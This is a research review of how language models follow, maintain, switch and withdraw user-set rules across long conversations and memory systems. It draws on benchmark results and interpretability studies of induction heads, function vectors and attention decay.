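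Giving a model more memory doesn't necessarily improve its timing. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on PM-Bench with several memory systems. MemoryOS raised the share of tasks done on time from 48% to 60%, but also the false-alarm rate from 57.5% to 84%. Their own system keeps a list of pending intentions and checks separately whether it is time to act on each one. It removes a one-off intention once the model has acted on it, but keeps recurring ones. With this system, Haiku did 64% of the tasks on time, and its false-alarm rate fell to 7.5%.

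After switching modes, a model also has to stay in the new mode, which few of these tests require. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) comes closest. It tests assistants that watch video from a wearer's point of view, and in some tasks they have to start a tool, keep it running and then stop it. Even the best model caught only 37.9% of the occasions for doing so, and the periods when the tools were running barely overlapped with the correct ones. However, these models had to spot their cues in video, which is much harder than reading a trigger word.

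## Experiments on keeping, changing and withdrawing a rule over many turns

The model has to keep replying in questions after the user writes "Marmalade." and stop when the user writes "Granite." Hardly any benchmark tests both keeping up a mode and ending it. Most give the model an instruction at the start and check whether later replies still follow it, which is like testing a mode that is already on. Fewer change or cancel an instruction partway through.

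### Benchmarks from 2024 and 2025

Multi-IF, from 2024, is an early example. According to *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, Multi-IF's developers expanded single prompts from IFEval, the benchmark of ordinary instructions such as word limits, into conversations. They then translated these into seven more languages, which gave 4,501 conversations. The user adds instructions along the way, such as writing everything in capitals. Each conversation has only three turns, so Multi-IF doesn't test whether a model keeps following a rule in a long chat.

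*MMMT-IF* (2024) tested models in conversations about images that ran to 20 turns. On average, the models followed 81% of instructions at turn 1 and 64% at turn 20. People who wrote reference answers for the same conversations followed 94% on average. The score covers all the instructions given in the chat, so the models probably had more to follow at turn 20, and the length of the conversation may not be the only reason for the drop.

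Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SysBench*, tested whether models follow rules in system messages. They collected 500 system messages from real use, which annotators rewrote and paired with five user messages each. In one example, the chatbot is a calculator that must start every reply with "Beep-beep". About a fifth of the user messages contradict the system message, which the model is supposed to follow anyway.

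GPT-4o satisfied 87.1% of the individual rules, the best result among 16 models. It satisfied every relevant rule in 76.4% of its replies. Its session stability, which is the number of consecutive flawless turns from the start of a conversation divided by five, was 54.4%, or about 2.7 turns out of five. All three figures describe the same replies, so how reliable GPT-4o appears depends on which one is reported.

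The last two numbers also indicate whether errors cluster. If a model gets each turn right with probability p and errors are independent, its expected session stability over five turns is

(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5.

With p = 0.764 this comes to about 48%. GPT-4o's 54.4% is higher, so its errors were somewhat concentrated in certain conversations, and more of the other conversations started with a long run without errors.

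GPT-4o did far worse on MultiChallenge, the benchmark that includes the children's film festival. Of its 273 conversations, 69 test whether the model still follows an instruction from the first message, and GPT-4o passed 14.3% of these. When the benchmark launched in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 58.6% on these conversations and 41.4% overall. The scores are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations that at least three of six leading models, including GPT-4o, had failed. The scores therefore don't measure how often models drop instructions in ordinary use. The conversations had at most ten turns, and scores showed no visible trend with length.

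Han (2025), in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, built about 1,100 conversations around nine tasks, two of which resemble parts of a mode switch. In one, the user asks the model to remind them whenever a certain thing happens later, such as a spelling mistake. In the other, the user keeps replacing the criteria for choosing a product, and the model has to apply the newest ones. GPT-4o came first on six of the nine tasks.

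GPT-4o's scores fell on five of the nine tasks as the number of turns grew. It could usually repeat an earlier instruction when asked, and 61% of its repetitions exactly matched the original wording. Han concludes that the model retrieved the instructions well enough but failed to keep track of and apply them. However, some of the tasks get harder as they go on. In one, conflicting commands with different priorities pile up, so later turns have more conflicts to resolve.

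### Conversations that last until the user gives up

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lets the conversation continue for as long as the model does well, because a benchmark with a fixed number of turns becomes useless once models pass nearly all of it. At each turn, software decides whether the simulated user stays on the topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one. It then adds, alters or removes rules for that topic, such as leaving out specified content or writing for a particular age group, and a language model writes the user's message. The simulated user quits after three failed replies in a row.

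GPT-5 did best of ten models in 150 conversations. Its conversations lasted 19.3 turns on average, and it followed every rule in 14.1 of those turns. Its longest unbroken run of such turns averaged 8.8. Gemini 3 Pro followed every rule in 11.4 turns on average, and Llama 4 Maverick in 3.9. The main score, robustness, is the share of turns in which a model follows every rule, averaged over conversations. GPT-5 scored 66.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 60.8%.

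The stopping rule affects these scores. Since a conversation ends with three failures, a model that lasts N turns can get at most (N − 3)/N of them right. The limit is 84% for a conversation of 19 turns and 62.5% for one of 8, so a weaker model loses points for its errors and also for having shorter conversations. Jia and colleagues also report that many conversations ended around turns 4 and 5, and again around turns 11 and 12, which they interpret as limits on how much complexity the models can handle. But no conversation can end before turn 3, so some of the first cluster reflects how early the stopping rule allows a conversation to end.

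No model recovered well from mistakes. GPT-5 got 73% of all turns right, but only 29% of the turns that came right after a failure. The stopping rule lowers the 29% figure, because every conversation ends in a series of failures, and a rule that was too hard at one turn may still apply at the next. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a bad reply makes another one more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found with running totals.

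### Several rules at once

Newer models still struggle when several rules apply together. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested 14 models on conversations of 4 to 10 turns, with one to three rules introduced at different points. A program checked the final reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, satisfying every rule in 48.4% of 1,245 tasks, and the average was 25.1%. In a second set of tasks, language models judged whether replies followed rules about meaning and style, such as keeping up the persona of a tour guide, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first.

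Most of the difficulty comes from having to satisfy several rules at once, though the checkable rules are also hard individually. One requires the model to include each of several keywords a specified number of times. With a single rule, the pass rate might be 16% or 41%, depending on the model. With three rules, most models passed about a third as often, so a model that starts at 41% would drop to about 14%. If that model had an independent 41% chance of following each rule, it would follow all three only 0.41³ ≈ 7% of the time. The models did better than that, perhaps because Xu and colleagues discarded any task that a strong model couldn't solve in eight attempts, which would tend to remove the hardest combinations.

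The length of the conversation had no detectable effect, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) also reports that compliance falls as the number of instructions grows, whether they arrive in one message or turn by turn. Written reasoning helped, raising Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

These results are encouraging for a user who sets only the marmalade rule, because a single simple rule avoids the main source of difficulty. A user who adds a word limit, a persona and a ban on commas while the questions are on will probably see more failures.

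### StateTrack-Bench: one rule, seven models

In October 2026, Zhu and Yuan published StateTrack-Bench, the test that compares following a rule with restating it. Each conversation has one rule, of one of five kinds:

| Kind of rule | Example or description |
|---|---|
| Number | Keep to an exact count, limit or threshold |
| Format | Give all responses in exactly three bullet points |
| Persona | Write as a Victorian correspondent, with no contractions or modern slang |
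| Fact | Remember a named fact or preference |
| Logic | Never recommend a product that costs more than 50 dollars |

The user then makes related requests without repeating the rule, some of which could easily lead the model to break it. For example, after the rule about three bullet points, the user asks for the pros and cons of several approaches. The researchers scored replies at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12. To pass, a reply had to satisfy both the rule and the current request. The table shows the results for all seven models.

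| Model | All turns | Turn 3 | Turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% |

Each model had 125 scored replies, 25 at each of five turns, so one reply changes the score at a turn by four percentage points. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each declined by only one reply, and three other models improved by the same amount. The average over all seven models went from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Without Gemini, it rose from 95.3% to 96.0%. Apart from Gemini, the models hardly declined over these ten turns.

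Gemini's 62.4% is weak evidence about its ability to keep a rule. The same model came first on the checkable rules in Xu and colleagues' benchmark. In a follow-up of ten replies per model, Zhu and Yuan scored the rule and the request separately, and Gemini carried out the user's ordinary request in only four. A leading model should do much better than that, with or without a rule. A technical problem, such as replies getting cut short, could produce this pattern.

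Of the five kinds, logical rules were the hardest and remembered facts the easiest. The paper gives two different sets of averages, but both show this. The set that matches the models' overall scores ranges only from 88.6% to 93.7%. In one failure, GPT-5.4 recommended $349 headphones eight turns after a rule set a $50 limit.

One failure by Claude Sonnet 4.6 is closer to how a model might break the marmalade rule. It wrote as the Victorian correspondent through turn 15, but at turn 16, after an emotional message from the user, it began its reply with "That's a great point!" and dropped the persona entirely. The same pattern appeared in 71% of the persona failures the researchers sampled. A test of the marmalade rule could include a message such as "My dog died this morning", because a chatbot's tendency to offer sympathy in statements may be harder to suppress than its tendency to state facts.

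The test is also easier than a mode switch in one respect, because its template puts the rule in the system message and adds that it applies to every response, whatever the topic, phrasing or apparent urgency of the user's messages. A user who mentions "marmalade" once would rarely give such emphatic instructions.

#### What the recall-compliance gap means

The models could still state the rule in 88.6% of their failures, so forgetting wasn't the usual cause. But such a high percentage is unsurprising if a model can nearly always restate a single rule, because it could then do so after most failures, whatever their cause. In the main test, the researchers asked for the rule only after failures, so there is no matching figure for successful replies.

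In a separate test of six models, which excluded Gemini, the models could state all their numerical rules at turn 50 but obeyed only 79.2% of them. All five failures involved rules that required counting something in the model's own reply, such as its words. Zhu and Yuan infer that the models had trouble carrying out the rule or checking their work. A rule like "answer only in questions" requires no counting, so it should mostly avoid this problem.

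A model may also follow a rule that it won't state. In the ten-reply follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule six times but stated it only once. In one case, it added the required word count to its answer in one copy of the conversation but refused to reveal its instructions in the other. The rule was in the system message, which a chatbot may treat as confidential.

Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, mentions another 2026 benchmark, DriftBench, which measures how often models break rules they can restate accurately, so the pattern is evidently not limited to one test.

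### Why only some tests find a decline

The tests disagree about whether models follow a rule less well as a conversation gets longer.

| Test | Rules in force | Turns | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MMMT-IF*, models of 2024 | Several | 1 to 20 | 81% to 64% |
| Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, models of 2024 | Instructions from the first message | Up to 10 | No visible trend |
| Canaverde and colleagues, eleven mostly open-weight models | One | 1 to 50 | Average accuracy down 26% |
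| Xu and colleagues, 14 models | One to three | 4 to 10 | No detectable effect |
| Zhu and Yuan, seven models | One | 3 to 12 | 90.9% to 90.0% |
| Zhu and Yuan, GPT-5.4 only | One | 12 to 50 | 96.0% to 82.5% |
| Zhu and Yuan, six models, rule checked alone | One | 12 to 50 | 94.4% to 90.3% |

Ten turns seem too few to make much difference, at least for models that can follow the rule at all. Declines appear at 20 turns or more, and their size depends on the model. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, DeepSeek-V4 Flash fell from 100% at turn 12 to 95% at turn 50, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 54% to 32.5%. The steep decline that Canaverde and colleagues found may partly reflect their choice of mostly weaker, open-weight models. But a model's general strength doesn't reliably predict performance, since the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4 both outscored the larger ones in StateTrack-Bench.

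Differences in scoring may also explain some of the disagreement. The pilot scored replies on handling the user's request as well as following the rule, and GPT-5.4 lost 13.5 points between turns 12 and 50. In the six-model test, a program checked only the rule, and GPT-5.4 obeyed it in 11 of 12 scenarios at turn 12, all 12 at turn 30 and 11 at turn 50. The two tests used different scenarios and both were small, but part of the apparent decline may come from poorer answers to the requests while the model still followed the rule.

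The tests also differ in who wrote the earlier replies that the model reads. In Xu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of them, so the tested model never had to continue from its own mistakes. MultiChallenge also uses prepared conversations. These tests can detect whether a model forgets an old instruction, but they would miss a model that breaks the instruction once and then imitates its own mistake, which is a serious risk for a mode switch.

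More rules make the task harder too. When Zhu and Yuan gave models two rules at once, the models followed both in 26 of 34 replies. Gemini failed all five attempts, and the other six models succeeded in 26 of 29. That success rate is lower than most of them had with one rule, though the sample is too small for a precise comparison.

A strong model given one simple rule will therefore probably follow it about as reliably after a dozen turns as at the start, and perhaps somewhat less reliably after fifty. These tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

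### Withdrawn rules and relapse

Ending a mode, unlike keeping it, requires the model to let a later word override an earlier one. When the user writes "Granite.", the marmalade rule and the word that triggered the mode are still in the transcript, and both remain part of the model's input for every reply. Cancelling the whole rule, and not just the current mode, requires the same ability.

Zhu studied cancelled rules with programming tasks, where software can check exactly whether a model still obeys a rule. In each of 67 tasks, the user asks for a Python program and then, one message at a time, for extra helper functions with particular names, which are easy to include because they may be empty. The user later withdraws one of these requests, and the model writes the program. A relapse is a program that contains the withdrawn function although no remaining rule requires it.

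The table shows how often this happened with Qwen3-8B, a small model. "Delayed" means that unrelated messages came between the requests and the withdrawal.

| Extra functions requested | Relapse, immediate withdrawal | Relapse, delayed withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, had no relapses in about 600 programs each. By a standard statistical rule, their true relapse rate on such tasks is probably below about 0.5%.

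In a separate analysis, the relapse rate was already 23.3% at the turn when the user withdrew the request, and it did not grow detectably over the next eight turns. So the small model failed to register the change properly at the start, rather than complying and then drifting back to the old rule, and later messages neither helped nor hurt. If the same applies to a mode switch, a tester could learn a lot from the first reply after "Granite."

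Qwen3-8B obeyed 98% of the rules that still applied, but was much worse at dropping withdrawn ones. In some programs it defined the withdrawn function and added a comment that the function was gone. This mismatch resembles the recall-compliance gap, but with a cancelled rule instead of an active one. Zhu points out that a model's account of which rules it is following can't replace checking what it does.

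The experiment makes relapse more likely than the marmalade rule would in one respect, because the withdrawn function belongs to a list of nearly identical requests. With eight functions, the model has to leave out one while including the other seven, so some relapses may simply be failures to skip an item. In another respect, the experiment makes relapse less likely, because the scripts contain only user messages and therefore no examples of the model obeying the rule. After a chatbot had replied in questions ten times, its transcript would contain plenty of examples of the old behaviour.

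#### Tombstones and up-to-date lists

Zhu also built a system called ReBIND to prevent relapse. It keeps a ledger of the user's rules and pairs each rule with a checker, a small program that tests whether the model's output obeys it. When the user withdraws a rule, ReBIND leaves the entry in the ledger but marks it with a "tombstone". Before the model replies, ReBIND replaces the conversation with a new list of the rules that still apply.

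To find out which parts of this help, Zhu compared five versions of the input to Qwen3-8B:

- With the conversation unchanged, the relapse rate was 13.5%.
- An irrelevant note of similar length left it at 14.0%.
- A one-sentence tombstone note that the rule no longer applied lowered it to 8.7%.
- A note that stated what to do instead lowered it to 4.7%.
- With ReBIND's fresh list, there were no relapses in 378 programs.

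The irrelevant note makes it unlikely that just any extra text at the end would have helped. The fresh list works because the withdrawn rule is no longer there to obey. However, about 6% of the outputs with the fresh list didn't parse as Python code, compared with 0.2% for the unchanged conversation.

The result for positive instructions suggests testing whether "granite" works better when defined as "answer in plain statements" than as "stop asking questions". The positive wording may work better, at least with small models, but the comparison between the two notes was exploratory, and nobody has repeated it with styles of reply.

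Zhu and Yuan ran a small test of changed rules on their seven models. For example, the user first asked for every reply to end with "END" and later changed this to "DONE". The models followed the old rule in only 1 of 35 replies. The researchers then added software that restated the active rule at each turn, but deliberately left the old rule in its list. The models then followed the old rule in 26 of 35 replies, but never did so when the list was updated.

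Reminders of this kind otherwise helped. A version that also checked each reply and allowed retries raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 54.0% to 78.4% at turn 12. But a correct reminder depends on the software recording the current mode correctly. If the software failed to detect "Granite.", it would keep telling the model to ask questions, and a model that would have stopped on its own would probably keep asking them.

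### Rules stored by memory features

A memory feature creates the same risk across conversations, because it adds stored text to the model's input. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested what happens when the memory holds both an old rule and its replacement, using five memory systems, nine models and nine workplace scenarios. In one scenario, an old policy lets software go live after a single reviewer approves it, and a newer policy forbids this.

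Two of the systems returned both policies and ranked the old one first every time, although one did so only after the researchers changed a default setting. With these two systems, the models acted on the old policy in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate ranged from 15% for Grok 4 Fast to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33%. When the software filtered out records marked as revoked, the models never acted on the old policy.

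The memory systems gave the models the text of both policies without dates or any sign of which was current. Adding an instruction to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%. Shen and colleagues therefore blame retrieval more than the models' reasoning. In an ordinary conversation, the order of the messages would show that "forget the marmalade rule" came after the rule itself. A memory that stores the two as separate notes can lose that order.

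Stored text can also affect conversations where it isn't relevant. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models lists of facts about a user and asked questions to which some of the facts were irrelevant. For the median model, an irrelevant fact distorted the answer in 53% of cases. This figure overstates how often that happens in normal use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies went wrong.

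They also tested the opposite mistake, in which a model fails to make full use of a memory that would help.

| Model | Misused an irrelevant memory | Failed to use a helpful one fully |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 91.0% | 12.0% |

The trade-off resembles the one between false alarms and missed triggers, but it isn't fixed, since Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both sides of it. Filtering memories by their similarity to the user's question worked poorly. As Pulipaka and colleagues made the filter stricter, misuse fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

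Neither experiment included a rule with a trigger word. Such a rule might be especially hard to retrieve from a memory that searches by similarity. A message with the trigger word "marmalade" would probably retrieve the rule, but a question about boiling eggs two turns later has almost nothing in common with it, even though the rule should still apply.

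## Evidence from inside the networks

When a chatbot ignores "Marmalade.", the reply alone doesn't show why. The model may not have found the rule, may have found it but given it too little weight, or may be barely able to reply in the new way. Researchers can look for the cause in open-weight models, because they can read and change the numbers the network computes. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Attention heads and other components add to these numbers layer by layer, and the final version determines how probable each possible next token is. Most of this work uses models far smaller than the leading chatbots.

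### Finding an earlier use of a word

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head makes the model more likely to produce "B" next. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes the continuation "sat on the mat" more likely.

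*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two steps in two layers. In the earlier layer, a head copies information about each token into the hidden state of the next token, so B's hidden state records that B follows A. When the network reaches the second A, a head in the later layer attends to the token that followed the first A, which is B, and copies it. This can work even if A and B never appeared together in training, so the 2022 paper notes that induction heads can in some sense work out of distribution.

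An induction head could help with the marmalade rule. When the user writes "Marmalade", the head would attend to the words that came just after the word's first appearance, "answer only in questions". To follow the rule, the network must also act on those words. If it only copied them, it would write "answer only in questions" in its reply.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested how much copying contributes when a model picks up a task from ten examples in its prompt. They disabled groups of attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In models with over a billion weights, disabling induction heads, which do the copying, did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as a second group, the function-vector heads, stayed intact. Disabling function-vector heads did much more harm.

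A year earlier, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reported that blocking the copying pattern in models such as Llama 3 8B made them worse at such tasks. Yin and Steinhardt think that studies like this partly measured heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. They also found that many function-vector heads start out in training as induction heads, but never the reverse. Copying may therefore be a step towards learning something more abstract.

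### Condensing a task into a vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few heads carry a compact summary of the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, the prompt might be "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", where the task is to name capitals. The method has four steps:

1. Record each head's average output at the last token of many such prompts.
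2. Shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.
4. Add up the averages of the highest-scoring heads.

The sum is called the function vector. When researchers add it to the hidden state in an unrelated text, the model tends to carry out the task, even with no examples in the prompt.

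A user sets up the marmalade rule with an instruction rather than examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best of their Llama models, which had 3 or 8 billion weights, adding these vectors raised accuracy on questions given on their own from under 20% to over 50%. The vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in models that had only learned to predict text.

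Instructions and examples mostly used different attention heads. Of the 20 most important heads for each, only seven were the same in the 3-billion-weight models and four in the 8-billion-weight models. Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector usually worked better than adding either alone, although for some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much. A mode switch would give the model both an instruction and examples, because each reply it writes in the form of questions becomes another example of the rule.

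Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied when the summary of an instruction forms. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights and pairs of instructions that apply to the same word, such as naming an animal's colour or stating whether it can fly. They copied the hidden state at the instruction's final punctuation mark into a filler token before an animal's name in a prompt that lacked the instruction. The correct answer then moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the network had summarised the instruction before the animal was named.

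Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced which heads were active afterwards. Early layers used nearly the same heads for different instructions, while later layers used different ones, so the researchers propose that the summary selects which later circuits run. This is weaker evidence than the copying experiment, because they only observed the active heads in the smaller models and didn't switch any off.

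All these instructions apply immediately, whereas a summary of the marmalade rule would have to include a condition and have no effect until the user met it. There may also be no "question mode" that stays on somewhere in the network. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only at certain tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. The researchers also couldn't use them to transfer tasks in Gemma 3, a newer family of Google models. A network may instead work out the task again from the transcript each time the task is needed.

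### A stated rule against a stored habit

When a rule stated in the conversation conflicts with a habit learned in training, both affect the scores that the network gives to possible next tokens. The rule affects them through attention. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains that the size of this effect depends on how much attention the rule gets and on what the attention heads pass on from it. The habit is stored in the weights, so it can affect the scores even if nothing in the conversation mentions it.

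Suppose a user in question mode asks how long to boil an egg. Habit puts "Boil" 3 points ahead of "Would", and the rule adds 5 points to "Would". If these were the only two options, the softmax formula would give

P("Would") = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 88%.

If the rule's contribution falls by half, to 2.5 points, "Would" is half a point behind and its probability drops to about 38%. So a rule can still have a considerable effect on the network when a habit outweighs it. These numbers are invented, and real networks don't combine influences this neatly, but they illustrate how a modest loss of attention could abruptly change the model's behaviour.

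The evidence on attention mostly concerns two competing pieces of text. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes a representative failure in which a system message and a user gave conflicting instructions, and attention concentrated on the user's words, especially in later layers. This fits the bias towards users that Geng and colleagues found in models' replies.

Other researchers have tried to help models follow instructions by increasing the attention the instructions get. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a fixed bonus to the instruction in every head, while *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) adjusts the bonus so that the instruction gets at least a target share of attention. Either method could take attention away from a conflicting message. When the rule competes with a habit of answering in statements,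 there is no such message, so the extra attention would have to help by increasing the rule's own contribution.

### Attention to early instructions

An instruction might lose influence as a conversation grows because attention is spread across more tokens. Liu and colleagues proposed this dilution as a cause of flip-flop errors. If an attention head spread its attention evenly, a 50-token rule would get about 5% of it after 1,000 more tokens and about 0.5% after 10,000.

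Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed that chatbots drift from their instructions because of declining attention, which they call attention decay. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system messages, such as "Always reply in French" and an instruction to be joyful. At each of eight rounds, they replaced the latest message with a test question and scored the reply with a program. In 200 such conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instructions and began to adopt its partner's.

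Li and colleagues tracked one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations. The share of attention on the system message stayed nearly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were spread evenly across all tokens, that share would decline smoothly with each new token. They acknowledge that their results show "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and attention decay.

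Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system message's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. In 16-turn conversations, split-softmax made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions better, but stronger settings also lowered its score on a general knowledge test. For the same loss of accuracy, repeating the system message before user messages worked about as well overall, though split-softmax was better early in the conversation and repetition was better later.

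#### A later test on small models

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the idea more directly. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by exactly the same text, and measured how far apart the hidden states remained. Since the later text was identical, any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. In trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion weights, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to

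t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers.

When α = 0.6, about a quarter of the difference remains after ten times as much text. In the smallest Pythia model, Xiang then increased the attention on the prompt to offset its shrinking share. This lowered α in the last layer measured from 0.65 to 0.25, so the prompt's effect faded much more slowly. A boost of half that strength lowered α to 0.48, while an equal boost to a stretch of the later text left it at 0.63. Attention therefore seems to cause the fading in these models. The full boost also raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 16%.

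But the result also casts doubt on how Li and colleagues measured attention. Trained networks often put much of their attention on the first token or on punctuation, which carry little information about the prompt. Xiang found that the amount of attention on the prompt poorly predicted how much of its information survived.

The effect on behaviour is less certain. When Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and made it write 2,048 tokens, a boost raised the share of entirely French outputs from 31% to 94%. With the 1.5-billion-weight version, 25 of 32 eight-turn conversations stayed in French without a boost and 27 to 29 did with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In long single replies, boosts also often caused the larger model to start writing about the instruction itself.

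Xiang also found that after 512 tokens of generated text, a program reading only a short stretch of it could identify the language of the original prompt with 81% to 84% accuracy in small tests. The program could no longer detect the prompt's wording, genre or details. The model apparently kept writing in French because it was continuing French text, even though the prompt's direct effect had faded. Earlier questions could sustain the marmalade mode in the same way.

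#### Whether fading attention explains broken rules

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), 12 models from eight providers worked on a software problem for up to 25 turns under three rules about what to include and five about what to leave out. As the conversation grew, they broke the prohibitions more often but kept following the requirements. The paper attributes this to declining attention, but if both kinds of rule lost attention equally, that alone wouldn't explain the difference. Earlier replies may have given the models examples of the required items to copy, while following a prohibition leaves no such example in the text. Mittal found the opposite pattern within single replies, where bans held up better than required endings.

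Reminders also help, which is consistent with fading attention. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit on its second and third turns, then complied as soon as the user restated the rules. This doesn't prove that attention had faded, because the reminder not only put the rule closer to the reply but also made clear that the rule still mattered.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) presents attention decay as one possible contributing cause of persona drift, and suggests that training models to give socially desirable replies may also contribute. That would fit the case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped its Victorian persona after an emotional message. Zhu and Yuan found that strong models follow a single simple rule fairly well for 50 turns, so any loss of attention in those models is evidently not enough to make them fail most of the time.

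### New words with trained meanings

A network turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer processes it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only those words' embeddings. They used 2,100 training examples per word, each pairing a prompt that ended with a request such as "Give me a {new word} answer" with a reply in the desired manner.

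They measured success as the share of the gap that the new word closed between the model's ordinary replies and the training replies:

(score with the new word − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score).

The average across seven reply styles was 92%, and the weakest result was 36%, for long answers. For five of the seven styles, Hewitt and colleagues also tried teaching a new word through ten examples in the prompt, without training.

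| Manner of reply | Trained embedding, Gemma | Examples in prompt, Gemma | Examples in prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Examples in prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 98% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 13% | 140% | 83% |
| Flattery | 103% | 30% | 109% | 107% |
| Refusal | 95% | 67% | 110% | 109% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 49% | 41% | 40% |

Since the rest of the network didn't change, Gemma must already have been able to refuse, flatter and give wrong answers with the right input. Its failures when given examples in the prompt therefore don't show that it lacked these behaviours. The two Gemini models learned most of the new words well from examples alone, so a model can also pick up a new word without any change to its weights. They did less well with the word for wrong answers. That may reflect a tendency to answer correctly, but ten wrong answers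 also don't make it clear that the user wants errors.

Training can give a new word an embedding unlike that of any existing word, and this embedding carries the instruction wherever the word appears. But defining "marmalade" in a conversation doesn't change its embedding, so the network has to get the new meaning from the definition in the transcript. The trained word appeared in the same message as the question, so the experiment didn't test whether a mode lasts or ends.

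Instructions in ordinary language could produce most of the same behaviours. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma questions about each new word and had a Gemini model turn its answers into a written instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared trained words with plain instructions on Mistral 7B. For short answers, they did about equally well (95.5% and 94.8%), but for child-friendly answers the plain instruction did better (85.7% against 69.2%). When a request included both new words, the child-friendly score fell to 23.4%.

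Existing words can also have unexpected effects. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word they had trained to mean "one sentence", its list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies too. A tester should therefore check what a trigger word already does before defining it in a rule.

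### "Say nothing"

A user might define a mode in which the chatbot doesn't reply at all. *The Silence of the LLaMbs* (2026), a blog post about a small, informal study, investigates why models fail at this. A model ends its reply by producing a special end token, so to stay silent it must produce that token first. In Gemma-2-2b, the probability of this was about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one empty reply in seven billion attempts. The probability was similar in Gemma-3-1b.

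The blogger's explanation is that training had never included an empty reply. After feedback from a specialist in the inner workings of networks, this simpler explanation replaced the blogger's original one, a conflict between the goals of post-training, such as being helpful and following instructions. The blogger had also suspected that the software blocked the end token at the start of a reply. When the blogger added 50 points to the token's score, the model stopped immediately, so nothing was blocking it.

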